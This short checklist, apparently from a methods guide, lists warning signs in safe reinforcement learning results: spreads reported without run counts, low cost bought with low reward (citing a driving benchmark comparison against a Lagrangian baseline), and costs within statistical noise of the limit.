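- A spread has no run count or definition. If a cost has a standard deviation above √n times its mean, it can't describe n runs.
- The cost is low, but so is the reward. In the hardest driving test by Tetteh and Fleming, 28.6% of their method's episodes had no cost and a reward below 20, compared with 5.2% for the plain Lagrangian method. They acknowledge that their policies may have been safer partly because they were less active.
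- The cost is within noise of the limit. With five runs, a mean less than 1.24 standard deviations from the limit doesn't settle whether the method is safe. With ten runs, the distance is 0.72.
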